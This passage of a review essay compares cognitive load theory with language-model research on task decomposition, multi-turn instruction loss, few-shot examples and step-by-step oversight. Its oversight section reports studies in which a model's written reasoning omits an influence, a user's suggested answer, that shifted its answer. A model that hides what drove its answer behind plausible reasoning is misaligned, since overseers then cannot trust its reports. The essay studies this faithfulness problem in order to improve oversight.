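Under the formula, larger steps make success more likely, because fewer votes have to come out right. But they also cost more, because two answers that each contain m moves only count as the same vote if every move matches, and the chance of that falls quickly as m grows. For a given margin, the expected cost is proportional to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With 99% accuracy per move, putting 10 moves in each call adds 9% to the cost, 100 moves makes the run 2.7 times as expensive, and 1,000 moves makes it about 23,000 times as expensive. The formula still makes large steps look better than they are, because it assumes that the right answer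 competes with only one wrong answer, whereas a long list of moves can go wrong in many ways.

Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes nearly every time, which is the main reason MAKER discards suspect answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues had software repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, more steps got two wrong answers in the first two votes. Repeated mistakes were still rare in this puzzle. When the model attempted 10,000 random steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

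#### Why this puzzle suits small steps

Meyerson and colleagues put a known procedure for solving the Towers of Hanoi in every prompt, so the model did not have to plan how to divide the task. They accept this limit and say they were testing whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether models can work out what to do. They have begun to test a version in which models also split up the task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

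The puzzle also has a very small state. Even after half a million moves, a list of which disks are on which pegs contains all the information about those moves that the next call needs. The votes cover both this list and the next move, so the information passed between calls is as reliable as the step itself. In the mathematics pipelines that lost so much accuracy between calls, the messages were incomplete and unchecked.

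Finally, software can easily tell whether two moves are identical, but two good summaries of a contract will almost never use the same words. A system that votes on summaries therefore needs another way to decide which ones agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this, but the model can make mistakes in the comparison too.

MAKER's success depends on getting several independent answers to the same question. A student who has just answered a question can't give a second, independent answer, so human segmenting studies don't explain that success.

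### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The nearest equivalent to segmenting for a model is a conversation in which the user gives the instructions bit by bit. All the instructions stay in the context window, so none are lost through summarizing. Segmenting brought small to medium benefits in people, but models do much worse when they get instructions this way.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. A maths problem might begin with the question of how long someone needs to make enough snowballs. Later messages add that the person makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

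The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

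The true loss may be larger than the measured loss. The 2026 version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* explains that a model given the instruction in pieces could answer after each one, and the researchers counted its best answer. A model that saw the whole instruction had only one attempt.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. When the researchers repeated the same conversation ten times, the models' best results were only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled.

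Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on them. Both models were much less reliable with even two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. If the models were struggling because the pieces were the wrong size, we would expect some sizes to work clearly better than others.

#### Restating everything

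Laban and colleagues also tested whether it helps to repeat the information. The table shows the average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
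| One piece per turn, earlier ones restated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The model then had the complete instruction in a single message, so the only difference from a new conversation was the earlier exchange, including the model's own replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even after new information shows it to be wrong. They advise users to ask a confused model to summarise everything they have told it, and to start a new conversation with that summary.

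Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much damage these earlier replies do. They first repeated the original experiment on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced every reply before the last in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a small part of the loss, which averaged about 19 points across the five models. The improvement stayed the same when Li and colleagues made the replacement text as long as the original replies, so a shorter context did not cause it.

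The effect also varied between tasks. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on calling software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on programming. An early draft of a program may be a useful starting point even if it is partly wrong. Among conversations that ended in success or failure, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

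Bad early answers are therefore only part of the explanation. Spreading the information over several messages may itself hurt performance, just as shuffling the statements of a word problem made small models less accurate.

#### Newer models and a remedy

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. When Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the older GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but lost 16.4 points.

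The models can handle the task when all its elements arrive in one message, and the elements are the same when they are spread over six. This counts against an explanation that a cognitive load theorist might suggest, that the task has too many interacting elements for the model. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) conclude in *Found in Conversation* that the weakness is behavioural, and they have good evidence that training can remove most of it.

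The researchers first trained five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to ask for missing information or hold back their answer until they had it. This made the models hold back too often. In the second stage, one copy of each model received all the information in a single message, while another received it over several turns. Training adjusted the second copy's predictions for the final answer towards those of the first. On maths problems, the trained models scored between 92% and 100% of the original models' scores with all the information in one message. No stronger model provided the answers, so the models must already have had the ability.

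This also suggests why segmenting helps people but not models. In the experiments on people, students watched all the segments before taking the test. The models had to reply after every piece, and most of them tried to answer. A student who had to commit to an answer after each clip of an animation might do badly too. Extra time doesn't seem to help the models. The two reasoning models in the original experiment wrote replies 33% longer than the other models' replies, and their performance fell about as much.

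A translation experiment by Laban and colleagues fits Prediction 1 well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated ten-sentence documents from German, receiving two sentences per turn, and neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A translator can handle most sentences without knowing what comes next, so few relations link the sentences in one turn to those in another. By contrast, a new condition in a database query can change the whole answer.

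### One agent or several

Splitting work between several agents raises the same questions about size, and the agents must also coordinate. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, used cognitive load theory to design a system called CoThinker. They reasoned that if a task is too much for one model's attention, several models could share the load, as people do in a group.

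In CoThinker, several agents work on the same task in parallel, and the system gives each one a different "thinking style" suited to the task. The agents share a running summary of what they agree on, who knows what and which questions are still open, so they don't have to reread each other's full output. A moderator limits how many messages each agent receives from the others. After several rounds, a synthesiser combines their work into one answer.

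CoThinker's gains were mostly on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. On instruction-following tasks, coordination did more harm than good. Shang and colleagues say the theory predicts this, because sharing a load helps only when the load is high. The accountancy experiments on novices had a similar result.

The argument depends on knowing in advance which tasks have a high load. In a pilot study, Shang and colleagues measured how widely a model spreads its attention over the text, which increased as arithmetic problems got harder. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. More detailed instructions lowered perplexity from 120.5 to 85.4 on hard tasks and raised it from 3.37 to 3.45 on easy ones. This resembles expertise reversal, but the increase on easy tasks is tiny. Shang and colleagues treat these measurements as support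 for an analogy, not as proof that cognitive load explains what happens inside the model.

Both of CoThinker's main results also have simpler explanations. Using several agents means making several attempts at a problem, which can improve accuracy even if the agents don't divide the work, as MAKER's voting shows. A synthesiser that merges several drafts can easily break a requirement, such as a word limit, that one of the drafts had met. That would be a loss at an interface, and it could happen on a demanding task too. A fair test would give a single agent the same number of attempts and record which requirements only the merged answer broke.

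The choice between one agent and several seems to depend more on how much each step has to pass on to the next than on whether the steps form a sequence. MAKER is a counterexample to the rule that parallel jobs suit several agents and long sequences of dependent steps suit one. Its million steps had to happen in order, and one mistake would have ruined the run, but a single call could manage only a few dozen steps. Research on part-task training hints at the same conclusion, since splitting a task did people no harm when they performed its parts one after another.

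### Do stronger models need larger parts?

Within a single call, the answer is fairly clearly yes, and Wu and colleagues' experiments are the best support so far for Prediction 4.

There is much less evidence on how to divide steps between calls. MAKER made one move per call throughout, so we can't tell from it whether a stronger model would have done better with larger steps. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula always favours single moves, but only because they assume that a call with ten moves costs ten times as much as a call with one. In practice, the model also has to read the strategy on every call, however many moves it makes.

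If we add the compute for reading the prompt to the formula, assume it equals the compute for producing one move, and keep the vote margin fixed, a model with 99% accuracy per move uses the least compute at nine or ten moves per call. A model with 99.9% accuracy uses the least at 31. The best number of moves per call then grows with competence, as Prediction 4 says, but compute explains this without any appeal to cognitive load. The calculation assumes that a model is just as accurate on the thirtieth move of a call as on the first. Researchers could test this by running the same puzzle with 1, 10 and 30 moves per call on models of different strengths.

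The experiments with split instructions do not support the claim about size. Strong and weak models lost similar proportions of their performance, and the number of pieces made little difference to either of the models that Laban and colleagues tested. But those experiments varied how much the user said at a time, while the model still had to produce the whole answer, so they are a poor guide to how much work to put in each call.

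The claim about natural boundaries remains untested. Laban and colleagues reviewed every split instruction by hand so that each piece was something a user might naturally say in one turn, and performance still fell sharply. Splitting at natural boundaries is evidently not enough to prevent the drop, but splitting in the middle of a thought might have made it worse. To find out, researchers could split the same instructions into the same number of pieces, once between requirements and once at random points.

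## Experiments on models: worked examples in the prompt

Researchers can use few-shot prompting to test Prediction 3, that worked examples help only a solver that lacks the procedure. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved problems before the one the model has to solve, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. The comparison with students is loose, because students are tested on what they remember after putting the examples away, whereas a model still has the examples in its context window when it answers, as in an open-book exam, and its weights never change.

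In 2020, Brown and colleagues showed that a few examples in the prompt could substantially improve a model's performance. In 2022, Wei and colleagues got models to reason in several steps by including written reasoning in the examples. That same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any examples.

### Separating format from reasoning

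In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples still help stronger models with mathematics, using 1,319 school word problems and 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

Examples seemed to help at first because models copied the way the examples ended, which made a scoring error rarer. The software took the last number in each response as the answer, even if a different number was in the box. In one case the model put the right answer, 6, in the box, but the software picked out 12. Scores were higher than without examples even when Cheng and colleagues blanked out the examples' questions and reasoning, leaving only the closing phrase "So the answer is".

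Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, so that any remaining benefit from the examples would have to come from better reasoning rather than format. Most of the recent models did about as well with no examples as with eight, and sometimes better, whichever of several methods the researchers used to choose the examples.

Examples still clearly helped some weaker models, including Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. They did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much smaller than the two 7B models but newer. Their benefit seems to depend on whether training has already taught the model to reason through such problems, much as "expertise" in the teaching experiments meant knowledge of a narrow task. Cheng and colleagues make the same comparison with novices and experts.

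They also argue that stronger models mostly ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in them with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B. However, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 word problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, and only 91 problems were in both sets. The examples evidently changed which problems the model got wrong, though almost any change to the prompt might have done so.

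Those figures also mean that Llama-3.1-8B got 86% of the word problems right without help, so examples had little room to improve its score. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on harder questions, from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, the researchers looked up similar problems and added them to the prompt with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time.

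All five models did worse with these examples. On the competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On the science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Some of this may be due to length, because reasoning models write long solutions. But Wang and colleagues also found that models copied steps from problems that only looked similar. One question asked for ways to choose some of 16 chairs so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The example prohibited adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that stricter rule to the chairs.

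### When examples displace a known procedure

A model could also have the right procedure and stop using it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, tested this with 60 tasks from five sciences. In one task, the model gets temperature readings from a cooling object and has to work out the surrounding temperature and the rate of cooling, then use Newton's law of cooling to predict when the object will reach 30°C.

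In the main experiment, the prompt contained ten examples of the same task with different numbers. Each gave the measurements and the answer but no working. The researchers used the same formula for the examples and the question, so nothing in the examples contradicted what the model had learned. They also tried two kinds of worked solution. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Examples in the prompt | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience |
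|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 66.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 55.3% |
| Same task, answers only | 72.7% | 59.8% | 85.2% | 72.5% | 68.7% |
| Other tasks in the same field, worked solutions | 77.5% | 62.2% | 85.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Same task, worked solutions | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

In economics, ten correct examples lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Worked solutions to other economics tasks still lowered it by about 11 points compared with no examples, so the lack of working in the ten examples explains only part of the drop.

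Jang and colleagues say that the worked solutions behind the strong result in the last row stated the formula and full derivation for the test problem itself. The model only had to copy the procedure. Students usually get a worked solution to a similar problem with different numbers, which the comparison did not test.

Jang and colleagues call the effect knowledge displacement. In one economics problem, GPT-5.2 had to calculate how much consumers gain in a market with two competing firms. Without examples, it derived the correct answer, 1,481.5. With examples, it began the same derivation but estimated the last step by drawing a straight line between two of the example answers, and got 1,544.8.

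To see how often this happened, the researchers had another model sort the written solutions by method. Without examples, all 600 economics solutions derived the answer from a formula. With ten examples, 482 did, and the other 118 relied at least partly on fitting a pattern. Those 118 were right only half the time. The switch in method accounts for about half of the lost accuracy. The other half came from solutions that still used a formula but were correct less often, 78.2% of the time instead of 88.3%, which displacement doesn't explain.

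The share of solutions that relied on a formula fell in all five sciences, by 6 to 20 points, but accuracy did not always fall with it. In geoscience, accuracy rose by 13 points. One task there describes a particle sinking through water and gives a "depth shift". Without examples, the model tended to subtract the shift from the depth. The examples showed that it should add the shift, and accuracy on the task rose from 26% to 100%. Jang and colleagues see this as a gain in score that hides a loss of reasoning. But the examples also clarified what "depth shift" meant. Among geoscience solutions that still used a formula, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.6%, so examples can improve a derivation too.

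Examples lowered economics scores and raised geoscience scores for the three other models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's economics score fell from 100% without examples to 93.1% with them.

Their most informative experiment replaced the scientific terms in each task with invented words and left the mathematics unchanged. Without examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 2.5%. With ten examples, it was 40.0%. Examples now raised accuracy in all five sciences, by 12.0 to 37.5 percentage points. The model was the same, and only its ability to recognise the problem had changed. This resembles, in reverse, the experiments that followed apprentices from beginner to relative expert. But without the scientific terms, the question no longer makes clear which law applies, so the examples may have helped by showing what the task was rather than by teaching a procedure.

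### Correct examples that mislead

If expertise reversal explains the harm, examples should harm strong models more than weak ones. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found the opposite on a simple task, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt had 32 examples. The researchers reversed the meaning of some and changed their labels to match, so the edited examples were still correct. For example, "I can say" that a film is wonderful (positive) became "I can't say" that it is wonderful (negative).

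On ordinary reviews, Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% without examples and 100.0% with ordinary examples. When all 32 examples were edited reviews, it scored 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.9% to 66.0%, while Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%. Irrelevant sentences lowered scores much less. Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% when facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all the reviews in the examples.

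The edited examples often helped when the test reviews had the same edits. On those reviews, Llama-2-7B scored 88.7% with edited examples and 48.0% with ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model, scored 99.2% with edited examples and 37.3% with ordinary ones. It scored 79.1% with no examples, so good examples from the wrong kind of review cut its accuracy by more than half. However, two small recent models did even worse with edited examples than with ordinary ones.

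Qiu and colleagues also tested models on logic problems, this time with eight examples that included written reasoning. On the hardest problems, ordinary examples helped mid-scoring models most. The seven models that scored between 53% and 63% without examples gained between 4.8 and 18.0 points. The three that already scored above 70% changed by between −1.8 and +5.1 points.

This is some of the best evidence for Prediction 3, because even the strongest model got about one problem in eight wrong without examples and so had room to improve. It also shows that size is a poor guide to which models need help, since Qwen2.5-72B gained 15.9 points, more than the 7-billion-parameter version. However, the examples also showed the required answer format, and unlike Cheng and colleagues, the researchers did not separate that benefit from better reasoning.

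Of the two weakest models, which both scored below 50%, one improved by only 3.6 points and the other lost 0.8. Prediction 3 implies that these models should have gained the most. A model may need to know part of a procedure before an example of it helps.

### Can examples teach what a model never learned?

That possibility is hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows exactly what was in its training data. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a 5-billion-parameter model, also called LittleLearner, from scratch on text from which they had removed almost everything taught after elementary school (Grade 5 in the United States). When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model describes it as a cat with two faces.

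The researchers gave LittleLearner mathematics problems from within and beyond the elementary curriculum, with three examples in each few-shot prompt. They wrote the examples in three styles.

| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems | Harder problems | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 characters |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 characters |
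| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 characters |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 characters |

Full solutions helped slightly with elementary problems and not at all with harder ones. The shorter examples did a lot of harm, apparently because the model imitated them and wrote less, which left it less room to work anything out. Here the format of the examples changed the model's reasoning, so format and reasoning are not always separable.

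The result for harder problems is less clear because their prompts may have contained worked examples of easier problems. The paper describes hand-written solutions for only 43 elementary topics. But the researchers also tried written explanations, which did cover harder topics. One explained step by step how to divide 3,432 by 12. These explanations didn't improve accuracy either.

Students in the worked-example experiments learned new procedures from examples, but LittleLearner did not learn them from a few examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues caution that learning from examples may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones, and that LittleLearner is not a model of a child. It sometimes does better on a skill than on its prerequisites, such as when it divides by two-digit numbers more accurately than by single-digit ones.

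### Is this expertise reversal?

Two accounts could explain why examples lower models' accuracy. One is cognitive load theory's explanation of expertise reversal, that an example the solver doesn't need only adds to the load. The other is that models use examples as evidence about which task the user means, including what the inputs will look like and how to reach and present the answer. On this account, accuracy falls when the examples suggest a worse method than the model would otherwise have used, or inputs unlike the ones it is given.

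If redundant material overloads the model, harm should grow with the number of examples, but if examples are evidence about the task, the first one or two should have most of the effect. GPT-5.2's accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 76.4% with a single example, and was 72.7% with ten and 74.2% with twenty, which favours the second account. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested did get steadily worse with more examples, but those examples were long solutions to similar-looking problems, which would strengthen the false impression that the problems were the same.

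Studies also disagree about the effect of prompt length. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, compared examples with random text of the same length in 12 open models that sorted news stories by topic. Models whose internal state responded more to the examples' content, as opposed to their length, tended to gain more from them. Only Llama-3.3-70B did worse with examples, classifying 114 of 204 stories correctly with them and 119 without. When Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to them, it got 121 right. The longer prompt therefore did no harm by itself, although differences of five or seven stories could easily be chance.

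Finally, under the second account, examples can help even a very strong model if the task is unclear. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra had to complete patterns based on paths through a network, without writing out any reasoning. With 32 examples, its score improved greatly, to over 80%. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that examples with written reasoning raised a score for predicting dementia from 0.563 to 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing. The examples seem to have shown the models which evidence mattered. The models mentioned delirium or other neurological signs in 80% of cases with examples and 13% without.

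Cognitive load theory can explain these last results, because a model that doesn't know what the task is is unlikely to have the procedure for it. The theory has more trouble with the film reviews, where the effect depended on which examples the model saw. Llama-2-7B could classify the reviews almost perfectly without examples, so all the examples were redundant, yet ordinary ones did no harm and edited ones sharply reduced its accuracy.

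Prediction 3 therefore roughly matches the overall pattern, at least in mathematics and logic, where examples help some models that lack the procedure and do little for those that have it. But the harm probably has a different cause than it does in people. To test this, researchers could give a strong model worked examples that use its own method in the same amount of detail, and vary only how closely the example problems resemble the question. Redundancy would be the better explanation if the examples did equal harm regardless of resemblance, whereas the model would be mistaking one task for another if only problems similar to the question did harm.

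### Showing a model how to split a task

None of these experiments included a worked example of splitting a task between several calls, but they suggest that a model given one would probably imitate it closely, including the number of parts and the length of the messages between them. If the first call in the example passed on a bare list of quantities, the model would probably do the same with the new task, and bare lists were the worst interface in the mathematics pipelines of Bu and colleagues.

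This tendency to imitate is useful when the user wants a particular format. Cheng and colleagues had to remove the format effect from their measurements, but it is valuable in a pipeline, where the next call or program must be able to read the message. It is therefore sensible to use an example to show what a good message looks like, including the relationships.

Examples are riskier as a guide to where to divide a task, since two tasks can look alike but have different dependencies. Wang and colleagues developed a method that might help. The model first compares the example problem with the new one, then writes down which techniques from the solution carry over. It uses those notes to solve the new problem without the example in the prompt. On the AIME problems, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34% with no examples to 48%. For decomposition, the model could write down which parts of the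 new task depend on each other before deciding how to divide it.

A warning in the prompt is less likely to work. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 not to fit a pattern to the examples, its accuracy in economics was 69.2%, compared with 88.3% without the examples. A user whose model already splits a task well may therefore do better to describe the required message format in words and give no example. If the model can't work out how the parts relate even when it has the whole task, LittleLearner's results suggest that a few examples won't give it that ability, though training on decomposed work might.

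## Experiments on overseeing work part by part

Prediction 5 is that an overseer who sees the parts of a piece of work separately will catch errors within parts but miss errors in how the parts fit together. The findings on cognitive load apply directly to a human overseer, who can think about only a few unfamiliar things at once. They apply to a model only by analogy, because a model can keep the whole work in its context window, though it may still relate the parts badly.

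A fair test would plant both kinds of error and give all overseers equal time. The experiments so far are less direct. Most measure how often an overseer reaches the right verdict, and some then classify the mistakes by cause.

### People who judge one step of an argument

Ought (2020) ran an early test with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of sub-claims, each supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to rebut each step.

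Other people, who had not read the review, judged one step each. Some saw a single sub-claim with its quotes. Others saw all the sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if every sub-claim was true. An argument passed only if the judges found every step likely.

Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judging step by step, they accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones, which is what we would want from a cautious overseer. But the researchers chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the results. It gave 69% accuracy, while another reasonable rule gave 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read even when it was false.

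The researchers looked at nine false claims that passed under a more ordinary rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading, but none established that the politics was why. The reviewer liked the film's artistic view of history.

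This is an error between parts, but it isn't clear evidence for Prediction 5. The people who judged that step could see all the sub-claims together and still missed the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and no passage in the review mentions what the argument left out.

Reading quotes in isolation caused a more obvious problem in another case. The false claim was that a film features high-school activists, and in the supporting quotes the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would know that they are immature adults, since one has graduated from college. But the clues were scattered through the review, and no quote of about 200 characters could contain them all. True claims had the same problem. One reviewer used a whole paragraph of description to suggest that a film was good, and no single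 sentence in it was strong evidence of the film's quality.

Ought had no comparison group judge whole arguments or read whole reviews in the same amount of time. Such a group might have caught the missing evidence or overlooked other things.

### When small checks should help a person

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out in theory when several small checks should beat one large one. They model the chance that a person carries out a check correctly as

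c = f(e, ξ) × exp(−ℓ/r(ξ))

Here e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the person's expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much the person has to read and keep in mind. The function f rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise, so an expert loses less accuracy from the same load. Splitting a check into parts lowers the load of each part but also leaves less effort for it. Correct work then has to pass every part, and the person could reject it by mistake at any of them.

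Their main example is checking the product of two large matrices. With the numbers they assume, a person who multiplies the matrices out makes a mistake up to 6.2% of the time, which is over their 5% limit for accepting a wrong product. The person could instead run five short randomised tests, each exposing a wrong product at least half the time. Even allowing for slips, the chance of accepting a wrong product is then at most 3.3%, and the chance of accepting a right one is at least 91%. If the full multiplication imposed half the load, it would also meet the limit and would accept more of the right products. Greater expertise can also remove the advantage of small checks, much as in expertise reversal.

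These results follow from assumed loads, and no people took part. The five tests are also unusual because each is short but involves every number in all three matrices. They reduce the load without hiding any relations, which most ways of splitting a review can't do.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss checking a conference schedule for conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, then checks some of them at random. If one of J requirements fails, each random check has a 1 in J chance of finding it. The six sessions from the theory section form fifteen pairs, so the organiser would need 44 independent random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one conflict. Checking every pair once would take fifteen checks and find it for certain, though both methods require someone to write the full list first.

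### Does the written reasoning lead to the answer?

An overseer who checks a model's reasoning step by step also needs to know whether the steps produced the answer. If the model would have given the same answer whatever steps it wrote, an overseer who finds no mistakes in them learns little about the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

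*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. The researchers gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model either wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote and answered sub-questions in one context, or answered each sub-question in a separate call. In the last case, a final call received the original question along with the sub-answers. This probably helps explain why answering sub-questions separately lowered accuracy by only a few points, far less than in the strict mathematics pipelines.

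Nobody could observe the model's true reasoning, so the researchers used indirect tests:

- They cut the reasoning short at each step and had the model answer. If it already gives its usual answer after one or two steps, it isn't relying on the rest. A higher score means that it relied on more of the reasoning.
- They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed.
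- They had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any fall in accuracy came from an influence that an overseer couldn't see in the text.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
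| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Answering sub-questions in isolation gave the most faithful reasoning on all three tests. Writing sub-questions was enough to make the answer depend much more on each step, but it did not stop the user's suggestion from influencing the answer. Preventing that influence required separate calls, in which the model answered the sub-questions without seeing what the user believed. In another test, where the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", the three methods hardly differed.

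The isolated method gets 18.2% of questions wrong, compared with 14.0% for chain of thought, but an overseer might reasonably accept this if its reasoning makes errors easier to catch. If an overseer who reads the reasoning catches none of the chain-of-thought errors, they would need to catch about 23% of the isolated method's errors for fewer to get through. If they catch a third of the chain-of-thought errors, they would need to catch about 49%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not measure how many errors overseers catch, so we don't know whether the lower accuracy is worth accepting. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the isolated method is more accurate than chain of thought, so the overseer doesn't have to give up any accuracy to use it.

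Reasoning can have gaps even when each step is faithful. The sub-answers sometimes supported more than one of the options, and the model picked one without explaining why. An overseer who checked each sub-answer would find nothing wrong. The experiment also covered only one model and four sets of questions, most of which need just a few facts.

### Splitting claims to check facts

Automated fact-checking allows a more direct comparison between separate verdicts and one overall verdict. In the split version, a model breaks a text into small claims, software looks up evidence for each, and another model, the verifier, judges the claims one at a time. A rule then combines the verdicts.

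The best argument for splitting a claim is that a verifier can miss a false detail among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that may accept a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supports two parts, even though it contradicts the third. The paper also describes a medical claim that a verifier judged correctly only after a split isolated the false part. The rule for combining verdicts matters too, since a majority vote would accept the three-part claim despite its false part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when its system failed to split a claim with several parts, it tended to accept the whole claim on evidence for only some of them.

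This fits one half of Prediction 5, that smaller portions make errors within a part easier to find. But splitting doesn't reliably improve the final verdict. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared verifiers of different strengths, with and without splitting. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. The coarse splitting method produced about three claims from each Wikipedia statement and five from each ChatGPT response, and the fine method produced about four and nine.

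| Verifier and text | Whole | Coarse split | Fine split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia statements | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia statements | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT responses | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT responses | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. This is roughly true for the Wikipedia statements, and it resembles expertise reversal. But on the ChatGPT responses, the coarse split slightly raised both verifiers' balanced accuracy, so the size of the parts also seems to matter. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of these verifiers, reports that GPT-4 performed almost the same when it judged two to four small facts instead of a whole claim, although this cost two to four times as much.

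Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the accuracy of judging a text whole with that of judging it in parts. Let A be the verifier's accuracy, which falls as a text gets more complex. Judging the whole text gives an accuracy of A(whole) × (1 − e), where e is the chance that one search returns misleading evidence. Judging the parts gives A(part) × (1 − E), where E includes errors from splitting the text and from all the searches. Splitting helps a weak verifier because its accuracy is much higher on the parts. A strong verifier gains little from judging parts, and the extra errors still lower its accuracy.

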